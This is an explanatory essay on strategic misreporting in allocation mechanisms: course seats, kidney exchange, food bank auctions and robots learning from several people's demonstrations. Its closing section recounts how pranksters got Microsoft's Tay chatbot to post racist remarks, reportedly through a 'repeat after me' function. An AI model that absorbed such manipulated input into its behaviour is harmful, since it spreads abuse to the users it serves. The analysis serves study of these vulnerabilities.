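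Wharton had previously let students bid artificial money for course seats in an auction, as some food banks do for donated food. Such auctions treat unspent money as if it had value to students, which distorts their bids. Student surveys from before and after Wharton replaced the auction showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness.

### Honesty in a large class

Under the new rule, the computer uses each student's report to buy them the best schedule they can afford. A student who cannot affect the prices or their own budget has nothing to gain from a false report, because it would only make the computer buy the wrong schedule. In a real class, each student affects the prices a little, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

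Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, define a weaker standard that the rule does meet. Suppose the other students' reports are independent draws from a probability distribution that gives every possible report a positive chance. A rule is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for any such distribution and any margin ε above zero, no lie raises a student's expected utility by more than ε once there are enough students. This standard allows small gains from lying that vanish as the market grows, whereas ordinary strategy-proofness rules out any gain, whatever the other students report.

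The new rule meets this standard, but the Harvard draft does not. Sam would gain just as much from listing A first with 3,000 students as with three, if the number of seats grew in proportion. *Strategyproofness for "Price Takers" as a Desideratum for Market Design* (Azevedo and Budish, 2011) presented an early version of the theory, based on the distinction between manipulations that remain profitable as the market grows and those that do not.

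The formal guarantee is almost meaningless for a class of a few hundred, because its proof needs many more students than there are possible reports. A report is a ranking of every possible schedule. A school with 50 courses has more than two million possible five-course schedules, and the number of ways to rank them vastly exceeds the size of any class. Real forms allow fewer distinct reports, but still far more than there are students. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a student at an actual school could gain by lying.

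### A computer search for profitable lies

Such an experiment requires rerunning the allocation thousands of times, and a single run of the original software took about a day on a large group of servers. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that solves even the researchers' largest cases in under an hour on a laptop. It also filled courses without error in every case they tried. At each step, the method adjusts students' budgets by tiny amounts to match demand to the number of seats.

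These adjustments depend on what students report, so they could reward lying. To guard against that, the method respected the random order of the original budgets, ensuring that no student would envy anyone who had drawn a smaller budget.

The search for lies started from a student's actual report and raised or lowered the weight on one course at a time, by factors from 2 to 16,000. It kept whichever change most improved the student's schedule on average, and continued until no change helped. Every promising lie then had to pass two more rounds of 100 runs each. The researchers tested three business schools with about 50 courses each. They ran the search once for a student who knew all the other reports but not the random budgets, and once for a student who knew only what the class was like in general.

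The table shows results for the school where the rule was easiest to manipulate, which had about 500 students. Each cell gives the number of students who could gain and their average utility gain.

| Rule | Student knows the other reports | Student knows the class in general |
|---|---|---|
| New method without the safeguard | 21 students, 13.5% | 20 students, 7.4% |
| With the original safeguard | 15 students, 8.5% | 11 students, 4.7% |
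| With the repaired safeguard | 1 student, 0.02% | None |
| Harvard draft | 107 students, 23.5% | 117 students, 20.7% |

At the other two schools, the search found at most one student who could gain under any version of the new method, compared with 63 to 87 under the draft.

One of the lies exploited the safeguard. Suppose Mia and Sam compete for the last seat in a programming course. Mia also wants independent study, which is free and has unlimited places, and she prefers it to programming. If Sam misses the programming course, he will buy a cheap economics course that is already full. To avoid overfilling economics, the method gives Sam the programming seat, even if Mia drew the larger budget. The safeguard does not prevent this because Mia does not envy Sam, since she would rather have independent study alone than the programming course alone.

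Now suppose Mia ranks independent study below programming. According to her reported ranking, she would envy Sam if he got the seat, so the method can no longer favor him when she has the larger budget. She still gets independent study because it is free. She loses nothing by lying and needs to know little about her classmates. Budish and colleagues had worked on the method for more than a year without anticipating this kind of lie.

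Their repair changes what counts as envy. When the method compares Mia's schedule with Sam's, it now assumes that she could add any free course to his. An honest Mia prefers programming and independent study together to independent study alone, so she gets the protection without lying. A version of the improved method is now in commercial use. (Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells it.)

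The search shows only that simple lies rarely help students at these schools. It would miss some lies that change several courses at once, although students would have less information than the search used about how the rule would respond. The researchers also treated submitted preferences as true. They could not test the original method, which was too slow, but they suspect that students could manipulate it too, by asking for a cheap course to raise its price for a rival.

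### An exact allocation with a known population

*Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) offers a theoretical proposal that avoids overfilling entirely. It starts from a problem with lotteries over schedules. Suppose two students share rooms A and B for four years. One is offered an even chance of A every year or B every year, and the other an even chance of A, B, A, B or B, A, B, A. On average, each room has one occupant each year, but no assignment can honor both offers, because the students would clash in two of the four years. The allocator must therefore choose a single lottery over complete assignments for everyone. Echenique and colleagues prove that some such lottery is always ex ante efficient and free of envy.

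Zhou's theorem shows that no rule can always achieve this and also be strategy-proof, even when each person gets only one object. Echenique and colleagues therefore accept a rule that is only approximately strategy-proof. The designer first specifies the share of each type of person in a large population and the resources available per person, then chooses an efficient, envy-free assignment for that population. The designer uses that assignment to derive fixed weights for each type. The rule then maximizes the weighted sum of reported utilities in the actual group and breaks ties in favor of the assignment closest to the one chosen for the large population.

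Someone who pretends to be another type gets roughly that type's lottery, and in an envy-free assignment nobody prefers another type's lottery to their own. So the possible gain from lying shrinks toward zero as the group grows and comes to resemble the population the designer described. Unlike strategy-proofness in the large, this guarantee holds for each set of reports close to the expected mix, not just on average. But the designer has to know the mix in advance. A business school could estimate it from past years, but would probably have to sort students into a small number of types, since a class of 500 cannot resemble a population with millions of types.

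### Allocators that ask questions

All these rules rely on students being able to state their preferences correctly. On Wharton's form, students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and enter an adjustment for any pair worth more or less together than apart. Before the school adopted Course Match, Budish and Kessler (2017), in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, tested the form with students who reported their real preferences. The reports were accurate enough for Course Match to improve on the auction, but mistakes still did meaningful harm. On average, students gave values for only half of the 25 courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs. When students chose between two schedules, their choices contradicted their reports about 16% of the time.

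Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, propose to correct such mistakes by asking each student a few easy, optional questions. Students first fill in the usual form. The allocator uses each form to train a model that predicts how much that student would value any schedule, and it also calculates provisional prices. It then asks the student to choose between two affordable schedules that the model rates highly. After each answer, it can retrain the model and pick the next question in under a second. The final allocation works as in Course Match, but uses the models' predictions instead of the forms.

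Suppose a student with a budget of 1 wants two of four courses, priced at 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The student can afford any pair except the two courses priced at 0.6. The form contains a small error for every course.

| Stage | Values for courses 1 to 4 | Best affordable pair by these values | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 85, 70, 50, 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Form | 75, 77, 42, 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
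| After choosing 1 and 4 over 2 and 4 | 80, 72, 42, 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After choosing 1 and 3 over 1 and 4 | 80, 72, 47, 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

Two answers are enough to find the best schedule, even though the model's values are still wrong. To learn more from each answer, the allocator keeps a sorted list of the schedules it has asked about and places each new one by repeatedly asking the student to compare it with the schedule in the middle of the remaining range. After 25 questions, it knows the order of at least ten schedules, and therefore which schedule the student prefers in at least 45 pairs.

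Soumalias and colleagues tested the system on simulated classes of 100 students and 25 courses, with mistakes modeled on those in the Wharton experiment. The table gives utility as a percentage of what the average student would get if Course Match knew everyone's full preferences.

| Rule | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
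| Course Match with 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Course Match with 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match with no mistakes on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

In these simulations, the average student lost almost 20 points to honest mistakes but gained fewer than 3 when Course Match replaced random serial dictatorship. Answering ten questions recovered more than 8 of the lost points. The main results assume error-free answers, but the gains remained high in a further test with many wrong answers.

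A student could also answer falsely on purpose. The answers affect only that student's own model, so a false answer works like a false entry on the form. If the student cannot move the prices, a false answer can only lead the allocator to buy a worse schedule. In the example, a student who falsely chose courses 2 and 4 in the first question would confirm the mistake the question could have corrected. Soumalias and colleagues argue on these grounds that their system is strategy-proof in the large, and they added the repaired safeguard against envy. But they do not fully prove this, and the argument has the same weakness in a small class as it does for Course Match. A search for profitable false answers, like the one for false forms, would be a better test.

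Training one model on everybody's answers might have required fewer questions, since students often have similar tastes. Soumalias and colleagues decided against it because one student's answers could then change the allocator's estimate of another student's preferences. Students would also have a reason to wait until others had answered and improved the model.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system in which a student writes one paragraph about what they want, such as a free day or a morning laboratory. A language model then uses the paragraph to answer about 300 comparisons between schedules on the student's behalf. It got about 72% of them right when told to work through the courses in each schedule step by step, and about 60% when asked for an answer directly. The training method allows for these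 errors, and in theory it can still recover the student's true values if more than half of the answers are correct and there are enough of them.

The simulated students' schedules were worth 19% more than those the form alone would have given them, compared with 14% more when students answered 20 questions themselves. About a quarter of the students ended up with a worse schedule. In a test with artificial answers, the gain shrank to 4% at 60% accuracy and became a 14% loss at 55%. The main experiments used a small language model from 2024, and a brief trial with a stronger one raised accuracy above 80%.

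Another language model played the students, turning numerical preferences into paragraphs. The researchers removed all seat limits to isolate how well the system learned. Every student could have any five courses, so nobody had a reason to misreport. In a real class, one slanted paragraph could influence all 300 answers, but this experiment could not test whether writing one would benefit the student.

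## Hospitals and food banks that report for the people they serve

Students, parents and cluster users report for themselves, but patients who need a kidney from an exchange usually depend on their hospital to register them, and people who eat donated food depend on a food bank to request the right kind of food. An organization that reports for others may have its own aims, such as covering its costs, and it can leave some people out of its report.

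### How a hospital gains by hiding easy patients

A person with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. Kidney exchange lets two such patient–donor pairs swap donors, or three pairs trade in a circle. Larger circles are rare because surgeons do all the operations at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain, where each patient's donor gives to the next patient. US law forbids paying for kidneys, so the platforms that arrange exchanges can reward hospitals only with transplants.

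The designers of the first kidney exchanges worried that patients and surgeons would misstate medical facts. Ashlagi and Roth (2014) point out in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* that standardized blood tests have since removed much of the opportunity to do so. But hospitals can still choose which patient-donor pairs to register.

Blood types make some pairs far more useful than others. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type if the tissue types also match, but type O patients can receive only from type O donors. Pairs with a type A patient and a type O donor are therefore easy to match, but they are much less common in the pool than pairs with a type O patient and a type A donor, which are hard to match.

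Suppose a hospital has two easy pairs whose donors suit each other's patients. If it swaps them internally, it performs two transplants. If it registers them with a platform, each has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants for its patients. But the platform could use each pair's type O donor to bring a hard pair into an exchange. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* that registering both pairs would add just under three transplants in total. Swapping internally therefore helps the hospital's own patients but deprives patients elsewhere of more than one transplant.

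### Why no rule makes full registration safe

Ashlagi and Roth use a small example to prove that a rule can't always find the most transplants and also make it safe for hospitals to register everyone. They credit the result to unpublished notes by Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver from 2007. Suppose North hospital has four pairs, N1 to N4, and South hospital has three, S1 to S3. Only neighbors in this line can swap:

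S1 – N1 – N2 – N3 – S2 – S3 – N4

Seven pairs allow at most three swaps, so one pair must go unmatched. If that pair is North's, North would have done better to hide N1 and N2. If it is South's, South would have done better to hide S2 and S3.

| What the hospitals do | Internal swaps | Swaps by the platform | North's transplants | South's transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both register everyone | None | Three | 4 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
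| North hides N1 and N2 | N1–N2 | N3–S2, S3–N4 | 4 | 2 |
| South hides S2 and S3 | S2–S3 | S1–N1, N2–N3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hide these pairs | N1–N2, S2–S3 | None | 2 | 2 |

If only one hospital hides pairs, there are still six transplants, but the patient who goes without one is from the other hospital. If both hide pairs, two transplants are lost.

A strategy-proof rule would have to remove the incentive to hide pairs by making fewer swaps than it could. Suppose the rule leaves out one of North's pairs when every pair is registered. If North hides N1 and N2, the rule cannot match both N3 and N4, so it makes one swap where two were possible. The same argument applies to South. So no strategy-proof rule that gives each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone can guarantee more than half of the possible transplants. Ashlagi and Roth show that a lottery could at best raise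 the guarantee to seven eighths.

In kidney exchanges limited to swaps between two pairs, the best known strategy-proof lottery guarantees, on average, at least half the maximum number of transplants. *Kidney Exchange* (Chen and de Raaij, 2026), lecture notes for a Harvard course, explains how it works. The lottery splits the hospitals at random into two groups and forbids swaps between different hospitals in the same group. It then makes as many swaps within individual hospitals as possible and, subject to that, as many swaps overall as it can. The losses from prioritizing internal swaps and from forbidding others do not compound, so the guarantee is half the possible transplants rather than a quarter.

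These bounds describe the worst case. An allocator can also settle for a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness, that each hospital will get at least as many transplants as it could perform alone. With circles of up to three pairs, this guarantee can halve the total number of transplants in a contrived case. It reduces the number only slightly in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations, which use realistic blood and tissue types and give each hospital an average of ten pairs.

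| Hospitals | Most transplants possible | With the promise | When all hide what they can match internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 |

Keeping the promise reduces the number of transplants by less than one, while widespread hiding reduces it by between 8 and 12. But the promise alone isn't enough to make hospitals register every pair, because a hospital can hold back an easy pair, wait to see which of its hard pairs the platform matches, and then use the easy pair to match one that the platform didn't.

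### Transplants lost in the United States

*Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism* (Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues, 2015) reports that most transplant centers were hiding every patient-donor pair they could match internally. Agarwal and colleagues combined records of all US kidney exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest platforms and found that 62% of these transplants took place within a single hospital and outside those platforms.

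Researchers could not see which pairs a hospital had kept back, so they looked for swaps that made poor use of scarce donors. In swaps within hospitals, 22.8% of type O donors gave to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform. About half of these transplants at the Registry went to patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney, while almost none of those within hospitals did.

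To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and colleagues simulated the Registry day by day. A platform of its size produces about 0.51 transplants per donor. Working alone, the median hospital, with an estimated 9 donors a year, would produce 0.16 per donor, and the largest internal program, with 109 donors, would produce 0.42. If all exchanges had been as productive as the Registry's, the country would have gained about 500 transplants a year beyond the roughly 800 it had. Under the most cautious assumptions, the gain is about 240. The range is wide partly because the researchers had to infer the number of donors at each hospital from its transplants.

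Hospitals looking after their own patients can't explain the whole loss, because such a hospital would still register the pairs it couldn't match itself. Yet only 41% of the hospitals that performed exchanges used the Registry at all, and small hospitals, which had the least chance of finding a match internally, were the least likely to join. Costs probably explain much of this. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and staff time.

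These sums are small compared with a transplant's value to society, which Agarwal and colleagues put at more than a million dollars, but a hospital receives little of that value. If a hospital gains $50,000 from each transplant and spends $10,000 on each registration, the expense weighs as much in its decision as a fifth of a transplant, although it equals only about a hundredth of a transplant's value to society. Some hospitals did have broader motives. Coordinators at Cornell's medical center, which used the Registry heavily, said they wanted to contribute to a national exchange.

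### Points for registering easy pairs

Platforms have in effect rewarded each registration with that pair's own chance of a transplant. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the reward should depend on how many extra transplants the registration makes possible. Their estimates show how far apart the two can be. (The pairs in the table have patients who tolerate most tissue types.)

| Registration | Chance of a match | Extra transplants it makes possible |
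|---|---|---|
| Type O donor with no patient | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Easy pair | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Hard pair | 0.36 | 0.05 |

They propose a points account for each hospital. A hospital earns points for what it contributes and loses one point whenever one of its patients receives a transplant. The hospital with two easy pairs would expect to earn 2.68 points by registering them, enough for more than the two transplants it could do alone. The platform can honor the points because it has many hard pairs to choose from, and favoring one hospital's hard pairs over another's doesn't reduce the total number of transplants.

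To discourage sham registrations, the platform would award points only after a match and scale them up to account for pairs that are never matched. A hospital would then earn 1.34/0.80, or about 1.7 points, when an easy pair is matched. After one point is deducted for its own patient's transplant, the hospital would be about 0.7 points ahead. If the pair were hard to match, the hospital would end up about 0.9 points behind after a match.

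Two earlier schemes reward hospitals differently. The first, by Ashlagi and Roth, holds a lottery among hard pairs and favors hospitals that register easy ones. Suppose a hospital has one easy pair that could swap with either of its two hard pairs. If it registers all three, the platform reserves a place for one of the hard pairs, but the hospital keeps both lottery tickets, so the other hard pair also has a better chance. In their example, the hospital expects 2.60 transplants if it registers the easy pair and 2.53 if it doesn't. They prove that hospitals gain almost nothing by hiding pairs when the pool is large and each hospital is fairly small, and the scheme loses only about 1% of transplants. But the proof covers a single round of matching, and real pools contain many more patients who can accept very few kidneys than the theory assumes.

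Hajaj and colleagues' scheme runs over repeated rounds and compares the number of patient-donor pairs a hospital registers with the number it would normally have. Hospitals that register more than expected gain credits, and those that register fewer lose them. The platform always makes as many transplants as it can, but when several sets of exchanges tie, it picks one that suits hospitals with credits. The credits a hospital loses by hiding a pair outweigh anything it could gain. The proof of this assumes that pairs who miss a match in one round never return, which is untrue of many patients. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the scheme also gives the same credit for every pair, whether it makes two transplants possible or none.

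Better rewards alone would recover only part of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the current rewards account for 55 to 120 lost transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond to them. The rest of the loss comes largely from costs that hospitals bear but society would be willing to pay, so the researchers recommend that insurers reimburse those costs as well.

The alternative is to make hospitals use a national platform, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do. Hospitals could get around such a rule by recording internal swaps as ordinary donations, or by registering every pair but setting the distance each is willing to travel to zero, so that only internal matches qualify. A ban on internal swaps could even reduce transplants. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, a hospital can match 30% of its pairs itself and values a transplant at $50,000, while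 the platform matches half of all pairs. The ban leads the hospital to register its pairs if registration costs between $10,000 and $25,000 per pair. Above $25,000, the hospital stops doing exchanges altogether.

After 2014, the National Kidney Registry began experimenting with rewards for registering easy-to-match pairs, but it apparently did not base them on the extra transplants those pairs make possible. In spring 2026, Chen and de Raaij still described hiding easy-to-match pairs as a problem for national exchanges. They count 90,489 people waiting for a kidney in the United States in March 2025. The estimate of 240 to 500 lost transplants describes an earlier market, so it is a poor guide to how many are lost today.

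### Food banks that bid for truckloads

Agarwal and colleagues cite the distribution of donated food as a precedent for their points. The charity Feeding America passes on donations from food companies to more than 200 food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005 it kept the food banks in a queue and offered the next truckload to whichever was first. Food banks that had received little food relative to the number of poor people in their area were near the front.

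Feeding America's queue treated a pound of potatoes and a pound of cereal as equally useful. The organization could estimate poverty from public statistics, but it couldn't see what each food bank was already getting from local farms and shops, which supplied much of the food bank's stock. A food bank in a farming region might wait weeks for its turn and then be offered more vegetables when it already had plenty.

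The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the replacement and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Each food bank receives an artificial currency called shares, with more going to areas of greater need. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Feeding America then redistributes the spent shares to all food banks according to need. Food banks can save shares and earn more by offering their own surplus to others.

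Suppose two food banks serve equally many people and receive equal budgets of shares. One has plenty of local produce, and the other has almost no local donors. The first can save its shares and bid high for cereal, which keeps well and is in demand everywhere. The second can skip the cereal and buy several truckloads of potatoes for the same number of shares. Neither has to describe its circumstances to the center, because its choice of what to buy reflects its needs.

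A food bank that bids high for everything soon runs out of shares, which discourages exaggeration. The system isn't strategy-proof, since a food bank that expects little competition can bid less than a truckload is worth to it. But saved shares keep their value, unlike money left over at the end of a course auction, and food banks that bid every week can learn the usual winning bids.

Prendergast later found, in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), that food banks chose very different food from what they had received through the queue. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimates that the new distribution raised the value of the food by 21%, or 32% after allowing for food banks' more efficient use of other food sources. These figures measure value by the food banks' own choices, so they can't show whether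 managers' priorities matched those of the families who ate the food.

Many food banks had feared that large, well-staffed members would outbid the rest. The designers therefore let small food banks borrow shares to bid for a whole truckload before they had saved enough, and let them bid jointly with others to split a load. Food banks without the staff to follow the auctions could ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them.

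Food banks were easier to bring into a common system than hospitals. Public statistics show roughly how many people a food bank serves, so it can't gain much by misstating that number. It also can't produce a truckload of cereal by itself, whereas a hospital with two easily matched patient-donor pairs can carry out a kidney swap on its own.

### Learning from groups or from individuals

Reporting through organizations saves everyone effort. Families would struggle to follow food auctions every day, and a food bank knows what no single family does, such as how much its freezer holds and what local shops will donate next week. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that kidney exchange would work well if patients registered themselves, because patients get most of their advice from surgeons at the hospital.

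When an institution reports for many people, its report can conceal conflicts among them. Suppose a hospital could arrange a kidney exchange among three of its patients but has no match for a fourth. A platform that promises the hospital three transplants can keep its promise by matching the fourth patient in place of one of the three. The hospital's total stays the same, but one patient loses a kidney they would otherwise have received. Ashlagi and Roth also consider a stricter promise that covers the same individuals, and they find that, like the weaker promise, it sacrifices few transplants in large pools. A platform can make that promise only if it knows who the individuals are. A food bank's bid hides even more, since a high bid for cereal might reflect a mild preference among all its clients or an urgent need among a few who have nowhere to cook. A model that learns one preference for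 each demographic group also loses this information about differences within the group.

Organizations also have more power over the outcome than individuals do. A hospital can withhold ten pairs on its own, while Boston's parents had to persuade each other to coordinate their lists. The reassuring results for large classes of students assume that no single reporter has much effect on the outcome. In kidney exchange, a fifth of the hospitals in the main programs supplied more than half of the pairs. Adding patients to such a pool doesn't make honesty safer if they come through the same few hospitals.

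## A robot that learns from several people at once

When a household robot learns how to clean a shared home, everyone who lives there gets the same result, whereas a school place, course seat or kidney goes to one person. Few strategy-proof rules exist for shared decisions of this kind. The robot also usually infers what people want by watching them do the task, rather than receiving a ranking or a number, so they can mislead it by doing the task differently.

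### One person and one robot

A person has no reason to mislead a robot that serves only them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this case as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. Only the human knows which outcomes are good, but the human and the robot receive the same reward, which is the outcome's value to the human.

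In one example, a robot watches a person make two office supplies, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip is worth 0.49.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. Someone the robot is watching does better to make one of each, which shows the robot that the two items are worth nearly the same to them. If the two values add up to 1, making one of each is better whenever the preferred item is worth less than 51/92, or about 0.55. The person gives up a little reward to be understood better, so this is teaching rather than misreporting. In simulations with 500 random sets of preferences, robots learned more from people who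 taught this way than from people who just did the task as well as they could.

### Several people with different goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the game to groups whose members want different things. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues did so in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their main model, each person demonstrates one sequence of actions. The robot infers from the demonstrations what people find rewarding, then chooses the sequence of actions that maximizes the sum of their rewards. Each person still cares only about their own reward, so people no longer share the robot's goal.

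Suppose the office robot serves Mia and Sam. A paperclip is worth 0.6 to Mia and 0.4 to Sam, and a staple is worth 0.4 to Mia and 0.6 to Sam. If the robot knows this, it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to each of them. If Mia convinces it that paperclips are worth 0.8 to her and staples 0.2, then 90 paperclips appear to be worth 108 in total, while 50 of each appear to be worth 100, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. Mia's reward rises to 54, and Sam's falls to 36.

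A cleverer way of learning from demonstrations would not solve this. Gibbard's 1978 theorem extends his result on voting rules with a random element to messages of any kind, including demonstrations. It applies to rules that give everyone a best message whatever the others send. (A technical condition requires each message to be best for a whole range of preferences, not just for one exact set of values.) Any such rule must be a lottery over rules of two kinds:

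- Under a *unilateral* rule, one person chooses from a fixed menu, and the others have no influence. The robot could draw a name and clean the way that person showed it.
- Under a *duple* rule, only two outcomes are possible. The robot's designer could fix two cleaning routines and let the household vote, or have the robot draw two routines at random before each vote.

As with a lottery over dictators, a good compromise can win only by luck, if the person in charge favors it or it is one of the two options. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that assuming a narrower range of preferences would avoid the theorem, since people often like several very different ways of doing a real task. They also rule out payments between the people and the robot.

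### Pulling the average

Common methods of learning from demonstrations are easy to manipulate. In *feature matching*, the designer describes behavior by a list of measurable features, such as the minutes spent in each room, and assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot treats people as imperfect planners who give a demonstration τ with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is its list of features and w the list of weights. The robot then looks for the weights that make all N demonstrations together most likely. The logarithm of that likelihood is

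w·(φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) − N log Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all possible demonstrations. Its derivative is zero when the features the robot expects to produce equal the average features of the demonstrations. In short, the robot copies the average of what people show it.

Suppose a robot cleans for an hour a day and has to learn how many of those minutes to spend in the kitchen. Mia wants 10, Sam wants 20 and Lee wants 30.

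| | Mia shows | Sam shows | Lee shows | Robot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Only Lee strategic | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| All strategic | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 |

To get 30 minutes, Lee has to show 3 × 30 − 10 − 20 = 60. If the others respond, Mia shows 0. Sam, who was satisfied with the honest result, also has to show 0 to get it back, as if the kitchen needed no cleaning. The average returns to 20, but the robot has learned false preferences for all three people. If the robot used the median demonstration instead, no one would gain by misreporting, as with room temperatures. But that works for a single number, and most tasks have many features.

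The larger the group, the more a person has to exaggerate to shift the average. To move the average of N demonstrations by one minute, they have to change their own by N minutes, so in a large group they soon reach the limit of what they can show. Someone who can submit many demonstrations doesn't face this limit.

Finding the best lie takes a little more calculation when there are many features. The strategic person looks for the demonstration whose features come closest to N times their own ideal minus everyone else's features. Fickinger and colleagues turn this into a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Feature matching therefore lacks the protection of some voting rules, which are hard to manipulate because finding a useful lie takes too much computation.

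They tested the method in a *gridworld*, a simple simulated map of squares that a robot moves across. An earlier version of the work, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), describes a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and 40 steps. The strategic person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the first feature, which the strategic person also liked, the strategic person did best by being honest. When the other person cared only about the third, the program quickly found a misleading path that drew the robot towards what the strategic person wanted. The simulated person knew both the learning method and the other person's demonstration. Real people seldom know either so well, though the cleaning example shows that it can be obvious which way to lie.

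### Living with one's own demonstration

A demonstration can also have consequences of its own. Someone who shows a robot how to cook dinner has to eat that dinner. Fickinger and colleagues call a setting *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. A person then maximizes

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does),

where β is the weight they put on the demonstration. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, Fickinger and colleagues state that honesty is always best when β is greater than M. A demonstration that is not the person's best costs them at least one unit of reward, which counts β times, and the robot's behavior can make up for at most M.

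β has to be larger than this condition suggests. The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but a robot that acts for 40 steps can bring a person up to 40M, so the argument works only if β exceeds the largest total reward the robot's actions can bring. If rewards are not whole numbers, the bound is M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best and next-best reward. Someone who values two actions at 10 and 9.9 loses only 0.1 by showing the wrong one, so β has to exceed 100. In the gridworld, too, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100, and social welfare then rose significantly.

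A smaller weight can still discourage some lies. Suppose three people vote among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a lottery settles ties. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. A lie can help only when the other two voters split between a person's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes that option win. Lying therefore helps if the second choice is worth more than 1/3, as it is in one third of all possible sets of values.

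Now suppose that people also receive the value of whatever they vote for, with β equal to 1. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 still does better by lying. The share of values for which a person can do better by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

Few robots are likely to meet the full condition. According to the earlier version, the weight on the demonstrations rises with the number a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. People usually teach a robot so that it will do the task far more often than they did. In the cleaning example, Lee's false demonstration puts one session 30 minutes away from Lee's ideal, but it brings the robot 10 minutes closer every day. If Lee minds every minute equally, the lie leaves Lee better off overall from the fourth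 day on. With N people who each give one demonstration, the liar is better off after N days, as long as the exaggeration fits within the hour.

The condition is easier to approximate when people do their normal work and a system learns in the background. A driver whose car records every trip would have to drive badly for months to mislead the system, and would still be only one of many drivers. A worker paid to demonstrate housework in a laboratory, however, never has to live with the result. Such a worker may have no reason to lie, but the consequences of the demonstration don't deter them from lying.

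Honest demonstrations can also fail to show the robot which action has the highest total value. Suppose Mia values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Sam values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would demonstrate it. To learn more than each person's favorite, Fickinger and colleagues propose that people take turns choosing actions, and that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not picked it before. Someone who prefers rewards sooner will choose their favorite first, then their second choice, and so on. An action earns one point from each person who picks it first, half a point from each who picks it second, and a third from each who picks it third. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks an action at random. Otherwise, it draws an action at the end with probability proportional to its points.

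Drawing by points is equivalent to picking a person at random and usually giving them one of their higher choices, so the rule is a lottery over unilateral rules, as expected from Gibbard's theorem. In the example, it selects the compromise only about 30% of the time. With M actions, the best possible social welfare can exceed the rule's by a factor of up to a constant times √(M log M).

### Tay

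Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters got it to post racist remarks. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack. PCWorld reported that many people suspected the cause was a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat a phrase and add it to its vocabulary.

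Tay shows what can happen when a system learns from people who know it is learning, want different things from it and face no penalty for extreme input, but it is a poor example of misreported preferences. The pranksters wanted offensive entertainment and asked for it, so their messages may have been sincere. There is no sign that Tay was designed to maximize its users' total reward, or that anyone calculated how far to exaggerate. If the suspicion about "repeat after me" is right, filtering what Tay could repeat would have helped more than a rule that rewarded honesty.

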